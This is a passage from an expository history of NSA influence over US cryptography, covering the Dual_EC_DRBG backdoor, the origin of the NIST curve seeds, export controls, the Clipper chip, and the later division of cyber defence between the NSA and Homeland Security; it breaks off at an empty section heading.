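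The NSA's wider purpose became public in September 2013, when newspapers published documents taken by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) quotes the published description of a programme that cost $250 million a year and aimed to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The reports named Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. Within days, NIST advised users to stop using it. NIST then dropped it from a draft in April 2014 and removed it from the final standard in June 2015.

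*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states flatly that the NSA put a backdoor in the generator. The case is circumstantial, because nobody outside the agency has published the secret number *d*, but it is very strong. The design gives an enormous advantage to whoever chose the constants, the NSA chose them and was unwilling to discuss them, and its internal documents described this kind of work as a goal. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former director of research, called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable", but he did not say whether the agency knew *d*.

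A backdoor of this type is supposed to endanger only the target, because only its maker has the secret number, but an intruder can take it over without that number. This happened to Juniper Networks, which sells firewalls to companies and governments. Juniper had built Dual_EC_DRBG into its products with its own value of Q. In December 2015 the company disclosed that intruders had altered its code, and researchers found that someone had replaced Q in 2012. The generator was already in the products, so whoever changed that one constant could probably have decrypted customers' private network traffic for three years.

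### The 2014 review of NIST

After the disclosures, NIST asked its outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it developed cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including Ronald Rivest, co-inventor of the algorithm NIST had passed over in 1991, and Steven Lipner, who had led Digital's attempt to build an A1 system. The committee reported in July 2014.

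The reviewers said NIST had to be able to assess the NSA's advice, using its own staff or outside cryptographers, and reject it when necessary. They did not want NIST to stop consulting the agency, which still had the government's best cryptographers. They recommended that NIST hire more experts, document its decisions better and use more open competitions. They also told it to examine its obligations to work with the NSA and to seek changes to any that hindered its independence.

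NIST already had a good model for this. Between 1997 and 2000 it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES, through an international competition in which cryptographers publicly attacked each other's designs. The NSA also reviewed the finalists. Its advice was influential, but nobody had to accept it on trust, because outside cryptographers could examine the same designs. Two Belgians designed the winning cipher, which the NSA approved for classified information in 2003.

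The reviewers' main remedy was therefore much the same as Socolar's in 1987: greater capability at NIST. By now, though, NIST had evidence of the damage. Its staff had asked the right question about Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, and outside researchers had published the answer, but NIST had lacked the will, or perhaps the confidence, to overrule the NSA.

### The origin of the curve seeds

The scandal also cast doubt on other numbers that the NSA had supplied without explanation. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which software across the internet now uses. A public formula, the Secure Hash Algorithm, produced one of the numbers defining each curve by scrambling a "seed", an arbitrary string of digits. This stopped the NSA from choosing that number directly, but in theory it could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only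 it knew about.

The best account of the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied them. He recalled making them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. After Solinas died in early 2023, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a prize to anyone who could recover the phrases.

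In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had found how the NSA generated the seeds. The NSA had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator found on many computers, initialized with the clock time, and had not used phrases. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the program and reproduced the seeds. The seed for P-256, a widely used curve, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program tried 20-byte strings in turn, discarding those that did not give a valid curve, and reached the published seed on its 1,842nd attempt.

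This leaves very little room for cheating. The most serious proposal for how the NSA could have rigged a curve, which Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, needed a choice among about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion (2<sup>30</sup>) choices, roughly a trillionth of the number needed.

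About half the valid seeds that the program produces are missing from the published list, and Valsorda found no good reason for this. He suggests a bug, or a step that used up some of the random numbers. His allowance of 16 curves more than covers the missing seeds, so they do not make a backdoor plausible.

Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians, argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outside researchers had failed to find in more than 15 years. But such doubt "chips away at trust" in the systems people rely on, according to *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), which was written for the non-profit organisation that received the prize money and runs a service securing much of the web. Valsorda thinks speculation about the curves harmed confidence in sound cryptography, and he now recommends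 the curves over Bernstein's rival design.

Until October 2026, the public could not tell the honestly generated constants from the suspect ones by how the NSA had presented them, because the agency had explained neither. If the NSA had published the program and its starting times in 2000, anyone could have checked the curves in an afternoon. It could not have published a similar program for Dual_EC_DRBG if, as the evidence suggests, it had chosen P and Q to fit a secret number.

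## Federal control of private encryption: publication review, export licences and the Clipper chip

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish encryption methods that the NSA had neither designed nor reviewed. They had not asked for the agency's advice, so it could not steer them as it had steered NIST. The government instead tried to review research before publication, required licences to export encryption products, and in 1993 asked manufacturers to install a chip that would let the police decrypt calls. By the end of 2000 the only one of these controls left was a lighter form of export review.

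### Research papers and patents

Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper on public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA. According to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), the NSA accepted that they had worked without secret material but still regarded their technique as classified, and now it was "out in the open."

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society that published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. He warned that articles and talks on cryptography might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied that it had tried to suppress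 research. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

The threat was plausible under the text of ITAR, which covered cryptographic devices and also "technical data", meaning almost any unclassified information that could help someone design or make them. A person could export such data by speaking as well as by posting a document (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). A wilful violation carried a fine of up to $100,000 and two years in prison.

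Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised Hellman that he could legally publish, but recommended that his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not present their own papers. The university might struggle to justify paying the students' legal bills, and a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On 10 October 1977 the students stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and nobody prosecuted him.

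The government had clearer legal authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believed that disclosure would harm national security. The Patent Office could question that opinion but not overrule it. On 21 April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device at the NSA's request. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed the device with anyone but federal agents. He also had to name everyone he had sent his technical report to, although his department's secretary might have given copies to anyone who asked.

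At about the same time, three inventors in Seattle received an order covering an inexpensive device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. Both cases reached the newspapers. The government lifted Davida's order in June and the Seattle inventors' order in October.

Inman told a House subcommittee that the order imposed on Davida was a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that researchers had already passed, and that a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. NSA staff had disagreed about the scrambler. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, rejected the excuse that a middle-level employee had made the Davida decision, because the law made the head of the agency responsible. But the committee praised Inman for requiring a board of senior employees to agree to any future order, and for cancelling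 old ones. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

The Act also left a large gap by not covering journal articles. Inman said that if Davida had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent, there would have been no question of a secrecy order.

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1975 a researcher who worked with the agency told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, that only the NSA could legally pay for cryptographic research. NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials repeated a version of the claim. When NSF staff disputed it, the officials said they "would have to get a law passed". NSF agreed to send them proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret objections. In 1980 NSF attached a condition to a grant for Leonard Adleman, one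 of the inventors of RSA, giving the government up to 60 days to review results that might need classifying. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording in a grant for Ronald Rivest, and NSF negotiated a different version.

### The voluntary review of 1981

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the president's science adviser that ITAR was unconstitutional where it restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The office thought review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed, and the opinion was not public until the House subcommittee released it in February 1980.

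Inman first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information on nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. According to the NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of limiting academic freedom. He then asked the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to look for a compromise.

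The council's nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group consisted of university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no security clearances and had not asked for any, could not judge the need for secrecy. In 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly suggest changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could still ignore the result. Davida, who was a member of the study group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

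Sources differ on whether researchers took part. Pierce repeats a journalist's judgement that they had "all but officially ignored" the proposal. But Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure, a substantial number for a field that then produced fewer than 100 a year. His count is better evidence than the journalist's impression. The NSA objected to only two of the papers and settled both cases with the authors.

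The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because journals were considering papers at the same time as its own reviewers. The review system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. A review that depends on personal cooperation can work among a few dozen specialists who know each other, but it can hardly work among thousands of programmers in many countries.

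Inman later said the damage was smaller than he had feared, because foreign users adopted strong encryption slowly. His priority had also changed. Citing the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs, he said he would now ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect private information.

### Encryption as a munition

Export licensing lasted much longer. Encryption devices were on the US Munitions List, with missiles and ammunition, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The list included products using DES, even though the government had published DES for civilian use. The trade was small at first. Exports of cryptographic devices, nearly all of them for keeping speech private, were worth $800,000 in fiscal year 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979.

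The State Department issued the licences but relied on the NSA, acting for the Defense Department, to judge the products. This gave the NSA strong influence over what companies could sell. Officials allowed some exceptions case by case, for example for banks and American companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 1992 the State Department and the software industry agreed on easier treatment for products that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a key no longer than 40 bits.

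A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit DES key has 65,536 times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a test message from Netscape's web browser, using computers at his institute and two universities. The NSA could presumably do it much faster. Foreign customers therefore knew that an American product with a short key offered little protection against a government or a determined student.

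No law restricted the encryption Americans could use at home, but the limit still affected them because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product. In *Stopping Science*, Banisar, a critic of the intelligence agencies, accuses them of using export law to influence domestic policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a background paper for Congress, describes the Clinton administration's approach in much the same way.

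In 1996 the software company Lotus found an awkward compromise. The international version of its Notes program used 64-bit keys, but sent 24 bits of each key along with the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. To break a message, the NSA had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while any other eavesdropper had to search for all 64.

### Who decided after 1996

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Companies had wanted this for years, because Commerce was more sympathetic to exporters. But the State, Defense and Energy departments could still review licence applications, and Clinton added the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. If the departments disagreed, they could appeal to an interagency committee and eventually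 to the president.

The NSA continued to advise the Defense Department on these applications. Commerce also required companies to send copies of their encryption review requests to a coordinator at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. The agency still saw the products, but it had lost some of its control because Commerce could now argue for a licence that Defense opposed.

Clinton also offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to retrieve the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the administration then retreated from this condition.

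| Date | What companies could export more easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products using RC2 or RC4, with keys of up to 40 bits |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit products, for companies that promised key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products generally, and stronger ones for US subsidiaries, insurers and some other users |
| January 2000 | Products of any key length, for most users outside countries listed as supporting terrorism |
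| October 2000 | Most products for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, with fewer formalities |

Under the January 2000 rules, a company usually had to submit a product for one technical review but no longer needed a licence for each sale. People who posted encryption source code publicly on the internet needed no review and only had to tell the government where to find it.

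### Code as speech

In 1994 the State Department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contains printed source code (the form of a program that people write and read) for several ciphers. It then refused to let him export the same code on a disk. The printed code had to be typed in before it could be used, but any competent foreign programmer could do that in a few days.

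In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in December that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. President Clinton had by then moved the controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and Patel ruled against them in August 1997.

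In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that the applicant had no adequate recourse to a court. The Office of Legal Counsel had found much the same faults in ITAR 21 years earlier. But in September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

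Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version. A district judge sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that people valued encryption code mainly for what it did, not for the ideas it expressed. In April 2000 another appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the question of whether the licensing rules were constitutional back to the district court, because Commerce had rewritten them three months earlier.

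Both professors' complaints were about publishing. A company selling finished products to a foreign bank would have had a much weaker argument that its sales were speech, and neither case established that it could make them without a licence.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. Officials worried that police who tapped these calls would be unable to understand them, and persuaded AT&T to use a government design instead. The White House announced that design, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993. The chip contained an 80-bit cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had developed and kept secret.

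The legal basis for the chip was a presidential directive, summarised in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993). No statute required anyone to use the chip. Under the directive, the attorney general was to ask manufacturers to install it, and the Commerce Department was to write a standard for federal purchases. The Justice Department could also buy encryption devices with money from property seized in criminal cases, which would create some demand.

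Suppose the police suspect a drug smuggler who owns a Clipper telephone and calls a supplier who has one too. A tapped call would work as follows:

1. The two telephones agree on a session key, an 80-bit number that they use only for this call. Each chip uses it to encrypt the speech.
2. The smuggler's chip also has a permanent unit key, which is different in every chip. It encrypts the session key with the unit key.
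3. The chip adds its serial number and a short check value, and encrypts the whole bundle with a family key that many chips share. It sends the result, the law enforcement access field, along with the call.
4. The police, who already have a court order for the wiretap, record the call. They use the family key to open the access field and read the serial number. They still cannot read the session key.
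5. They send a written request to two escrow agents, each of which holds half the information needed to reconstruct the unit key. Neither half is any use alone.
6. A special decryption device combines the halves into the unit key, uses this to recover the session key, and decrypts the speech.

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named NIST and a division of the Treasury Department as the escrow agents. A request for a chip's keys had to identify the chip, the agency, and the wiretap's legal authority and duration, and a lawyer on the case had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. When the authorisation ended, the decryption device was supposed to stop being able to decrypt calls from that chip.

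### The case for the chip

Courts had long allowed the police to tap telephones in investigations of serious crimes, and Clipper's supporters argued with good reason that encryption could make a valid court order worthless. The National Academies list several cases that relied on wiretaps, including an investigation of corruption and fraud in defence contracts that led to 65 convictions and more than $250 million in fines and other recoveries. In another case, wiretaps led directly to a 1992 raid in Miami that yielded 15,000 pounds of cocaine and 22 arrests.

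The chip gave the police no new authority to listen to calls. It would have protected people from illegal police wiretaps better than an ordinary telephone did, because an officer would hear only noise without the help of both escrow agents. Skipjack was also much stronger than DES, so it would have protected users better against thieves, competitors and foreign governments.

NIST acknowledged that the police had so far encountered very little encryption, because it was expensive and difficult to use. Officials wanted to act before cheap products made encryption common, which was reasonable, since they could not easily replace millions of telephones later. But they were asking the public to accept a definite risk in return for a benefit that nobody could yet measure.

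### The public comments

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard: 22 from government organisations, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the total partly reflects one group's organising. The industry responses are harder to discount. Of the 22 industry organisations, 15 objected to the secret cipher and 19 complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would work, as did seven federal organisations.

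NIST replied that the cipher had to stay secret because manufacturers could otherwise build devices that used it without key escrow. Independent experts had examined the cipher. NIST considered the escrow procedures the attorney general's responsibility and outside the scope of a technical standard. This was a weak answer, since the system depended on who held the keys and when they would release them.

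One industry organisation pointed out that anyone who obtained a unit key could decrypt every past and future call encrypted by that chip, and that designers could prevent this. NIST agreed that the current chip had no technical limit to prevent it, but said that official procedures would control the use of keys. The Department of Justice (1994) stated in those procedures, however, that violating them would not be grounds for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence from a trial, so a defendant would have had little means of enforcing these safeguards.

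NIST revised the standard to require two separately generated key components, as one individual had asked. The revised standard also required both sides of a conversation to use the same session key, so the police would need the unit key of only one telephone. The escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The Commerce Secretary approved the standard in February 1994, and it remained voluntary even for federal agencies.

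### Blaze's finding and the lack of buyers

In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow system. To stop users from leaving out the access field, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid one. But the chip tested validity with a check value of only 16 bits, so a user could find a false field that passed by trial and error. The call would still be encrypted with Skipjack, but police could not use the false field to decrypt it.

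An NSA official replied that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would choose a simpler method. He was probably right, since a criminal could encrypt a message with another program before sending it, or just not buy a Clipper telephone. But this was also a good argument against the chip. Several people had told NIST that criminals were unlikely to use it, and NIST had answered only that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widespread and affordable. A voluntary system could catch careless criminals only if almost everyone used it.

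Few people bought AT&T's Clipper telephones. The FBI bought about 9,000, more than half of all those sold. Private customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to pay extra for a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. From 1995 the administration promoted versions in which private organisations would hold the keys. The NSA declassified Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, in 1998, and NIST withdrew the Clipper standard in 2015.

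At Congress's request, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, studied federal encryption policy as a whole. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) presents export controls as a conflict between signals intelligence and the security needs of legitimate businesses. The council's committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government relax export controls without abolishing them, leave Americans free to use any encryption within the United States, and try key escrow for its own communications before pressing it on others. Most of the committee's members had received classified briefings, and the committee found that people could debate the main questions without access to secrets. This finding weakened officials' frequent claim that critics would agree with them if they knew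 more.

### Why the government gave way

Clipper failed because too few people bought it. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government and gave doubtful buyers another reason to stay away. Engineers could have fixed that flaw by lengthening the check value, but customers still would not have wanted the escrow. The courts played no part in the failure, and Congress played little beyond never making the chip compulsory.

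The end of most export controls is harder to explain. Foreign competition certainly mattered. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Not all of them were good, but foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could get it without an American licence. By then the controls were costing American companies sales and doing less and less for the NSA.

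Companies took this argument to Congress. In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls, but the House Intelligence Committee removed her bill's provisions from a larger bill after what Schneier calls a massive lobbying effort by the NSA. In 1997 the same committee voted to require that encryption sold in the United States give the police access, a requirement the FBI's director supported. Neither side could pass a law. But by 1999 more than 250 of the 435 members of the House had sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports, which gave the administration good reason to act before a vote.

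The lawsuits probably had a narrower effect. The government made its early concessions to banks, insurers and the subsidiaries of American companies, which were the software industry's customers. It did not free published source code until January 2000, eight months after Bernstein's victory in the appeals court. If the courts had driven the policy, the government would probably have freed source code first. It seems to have exempted publicly posted code to avoid losing that case for good, and to have made the other changes in response to business.

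The NSA may also have conceded less in 1998 than it seemed to. The administration freed 56-bit products for export that September, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation announced its machine for breaking DES, a 56-bit cipher. An intelligence agency with a far larger budget could presumably break it too. The rules of 2000, however, were a real loss for signals intelligence because they allowed keys too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility. Even so, the technical reviews still gave the NSA advance knowledge of the design of many products used by foreign customers.

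None of this gave companies a permanent right to export encryption. Congress had not passed a law lifting the controls, and the only appeals court decision against the licensing rules had been withdrawn. The ruling in Junger's case would make it hard to require licences again for publishing source code, but Commerce could tighten the rules for commercial products by issuing a new regulation.

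## Dividing cyber defence between the NSA and a civilian agency

By 2000 the NSA had lost most of its control over private encryption, but it still knew more than any civilian agency about how foreign governments broke into computers. Banks, power companies and civilian departments could have used that knowledge, but trust was an obstacle. Greer, the NSA lawyer, wrote that Americans are highly suspicious of institutions that combine power with secrecy, such as the NSA. The government therefore tried to have a civilian department deal with companies and the public while the NSA supplied that department with expertise.

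### Homeland Security and the 2008 initiative

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The department inherited several small offices that worked on civilian networks, including one from Commerce and most of an FBI centre, and in 2003 it opened a National Cyber Security Division. The division's director, Amit Yoran, left after about a year. *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs*, in Scientific American, reports that he felt the Bush administration was neglecting cybersecurity.

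In January 2008 President Bush signed a classified directive that began the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. One of its main projects was to expand EINSTEIN, a Homeland Security system that inspects traffic entering and leaving civilian agencies' networks. EINSTEIN compares the traffic with "signatures", patterns that known attacks leave, and raises an alarm when it finds a match. A later version could also block the traffic, using NSA technology and what the NSA had learned about foreign attackers. According to a summary the White House released in 2010, Homeland Security could send alerts to the NSA, but without the content of anyone's communications.

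Greer thought secrecy about much of the initiative had limited public discussion of it. A civilian agency could hardly reassure people about the NSA's role if it could not say what that role was.

### Beckström's resignation

Bush also set up a National Cyber Security Center in the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate the government's defences. Its first director, the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Rod Beckström, started in March 2008 and resigned a year later. In a letter of 5 March 2009 to Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano, he complained that the "NSA currently dominates most national cyber-efforts" and called this a bad strategy, eWeek's *After Only 12 Months Another U.S. Cyber Chief Resigns* reported.

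Beckström argued that intelligence work has a very different culture from running or securing networks. He also thought it dangerous for one organisation to handle all the top-level security and monitoring of government networks. Dark Reading's *U.S. Cybersecurity Director Resigns, Blames NSA* describes this as a warning about a threat to democratic processes. He also complained that his centre had received only five weeks of funding in the previous year. Homeland Security replied that it had a "strong relationship" with the NSA.

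Beckström wrote that the NSA controlled Homeland Security's cyber work through the staff it lent, the technology it supplied and a plan to move civilian offices to an NSA building at Fort Meade. NIST had been in much the same position as Homeland Security over encryption in the 1980s. Beckström was hardly a neutral witness, since he had lost a fight over his own office, but he did not accuse the NSA of breaking the law.

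### The 2010 exchange of staff

On 13 October 2010 Napolitano and the defense secretary, Robert Gates, announced an agreement that formalised such loans of staff. Under DHS and DoD's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2010), a senior Homeland Security official would work at the NSA but outside its chain of command. Other Homeland Security employees would join this official, including lawyers and specialists in privacy and civil rights. The NSA and Cyber Command would each place a group at Homeland Security's cyber operations centre.

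If Homeland Security needed the NSA's help to understand an intrusion at a power company, its official at the NSA would submit the request and argue for it. The NSA would then decide how far it could help, given the law and the demands of its own mission. The military could also request help from Homeland Security. The deputy secretaries of the two departments would review the work every month, and either department could leave the agreement on 30 days' notice.

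This arrangement protected the civilian side better than the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA. Each department supervised its own people and kept its existing legal powers, and neither could stop the other's work by disagreeing. But Homeland Security still depended on the NSA's willingness to help. Federal News Network's *NSA, DHS Trade Players for Net Defense* (2010) repeated a comment from *Wired* that the line between civilian and military networks was getting "fuzzier and fuzzier".

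The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that officials had planned and carried out joint work under this agreement and another from 2015. The departments signed a further memorandum in October 2018 to clarify their roles, which suggests that the earlier agreements had left some doubt about them.

### Where should companies send threat data?

The 2010 agreement did not give companies a reason to report attacks. A company that shared evidence of an attack risked a lawsuit from customers whose data it disclosed, or an antitrust complaint if it worked with competitors. From 2012, Congress considered bills to remove these risks, and its committees fought over which agency should receive the data.

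| Bill | Main backers | Where companies could send data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, 2012 | House Intelligence Committee | Any federal agency, including the NSA | Passed the House; no Senate vote |
| Cybersecurity Act of 2012 | Senators Lieberman and Collins | Civilian exchanges | Blocked twice in the Senate |
| SECURE IT Act, 2012 | Senator McCain and other Republicans | Existing federal centres, including the NSA's | No vote |
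| Protecting Cyber Networks Act, 2015 | House Intelligence Committee | Several departments and the Director of National Intelligence, but not Defense | Passed the House |
| National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act, 2015 | House Homeland Security Committee | Homeland Security's centre | Passed the House |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Homeland Security, which would forward the data | Passed the Senate |

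Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the 2012 House Intelligence bill would override existing privacy laws, would not require companies to remove irrelevant personal information, and would let them send customers' data straight to a military intelligence agency. The White House threatened to veto the bill, and repeated the threat when the House passed a revised version in 2013. Two months after that vote, Edward Snowden's first disclosures about NSA surveillance made the bill much harder to defend.

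Supporters of direct sharing had a good argument about speed. An attack can spread from one company to the next in minutes, and every civilian check would delay the data reaching NSA analysts, who might recognise a foreign intruder that Homeland Security had never seen.

By 2015 all the main bills kept the NSA from receiving the data first, and the argument moved to what Homeland Security could do to the data before passing it on. The department's deputy secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, warned that the Senate bill could sweep away important privacy protections. His department had an interest in controlling the data, but the warning was reasonable. On 27 October 2015 the Senate rejected amendments from Ron Wyden, who wanted companies to remove more personal information, and Al Franken, who wanted narrower definitions of a threat. It passed the bill the same day. Negotiators merged it with parts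 of the House bills, and President Obama signed the result on 18 December.

### The rules in the 2015 Act

Suppose a bank receives an email carrying malicious software. Under the Act it may share the sender's internet address and a description of the software, but it does not have to. It must first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, such as a customer's account details quoted in the message. If it then sends the rest to Homeland Security's portal, nobody can sue it for sharing the data. If it sent the same data only to the NSA, it would generally not have that protection.

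The portal automatically forwards the data to seven recipients, listed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015): the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA can receive the bank's report through Defense almost as soon as Homeland Security does. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, all seven agency heads must agree to any check that delays or changes the data before it reaches the other agencies, and the check must affect every recipient equally. Homeland Security therefore cannot decide alone to withhold data from the NSA.

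Congress stopped the NSA from running its own portal. The president may open a second portal at another agency after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but not at any part of the Defense Department, including the NSA. The NSA may still help to build a civilian portal, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, celebrated the Department of Homeland Security's position as the "sole portal" in an op-ed quoted by the blog emptywheel. The department did receive the data first, but the privacy groups were right that the NSA could still get it.

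The Act's limits on how agencies use the data are the stronger protection. An agency that receives the data may use it for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death or serious physical or economic harm, to protect children, or to investigate certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It may not use the data to regulate a company's lawful activities. Critics objected to the list of crimes because investigators could obtain evidence from a company without a warrant. The Act also exempts the data from freedom of information requests, so the public must rely on inspectors general and GAO to find out whether agencies follow the rules.

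### CISA and the evidence on performance

In November 2018 Congress turned the Homeland Security directorate responsible for civilian cyber defence into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The new agency had a recognisable name and its own director, but few new powers. It took over Automated Indicator Sharing, the free service that Homeland Security had opened in 2016 to carry out the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

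The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). They count threat indicators, such as malicious internet addresses, together with defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
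| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume depended on a few large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because one federal partner, which had been sharing about 9 million items, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a single cybersecurity platform joined, supplying 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit. The service costs about $1 million a month, which would come to roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

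The quality of shared indicators was a problem even when participation was at its peak. Users interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) said most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. A bank might receive an internet address without learning who used it or what they were after. The auditors blamed limited software, too few staff and outside factors. The division of labour probably also contributed. CISA's analysts take some indicators from classified sources and remove the secret parts before sharing them, and the background that would explain an indicator may stay classified.

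GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing and noting that companies previously had no readily available way to share information. It also cited the intelligence community's inspector general, who found in 2023 that agencies had removed personal information before sharing. That is some evidence against the worst privacy fears, although it rests on the agencies' own inspectors.

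None of this shows that the NSA would have run the service better. An NSA portal would have had access to more context but the same trouble declassifying it, and some companies would have been warier of joining. The Congressional Research Service already doubted in *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (June 2015) that the House bills would do much to reduce companies' reluctance to share.

### The Act's status in 2026

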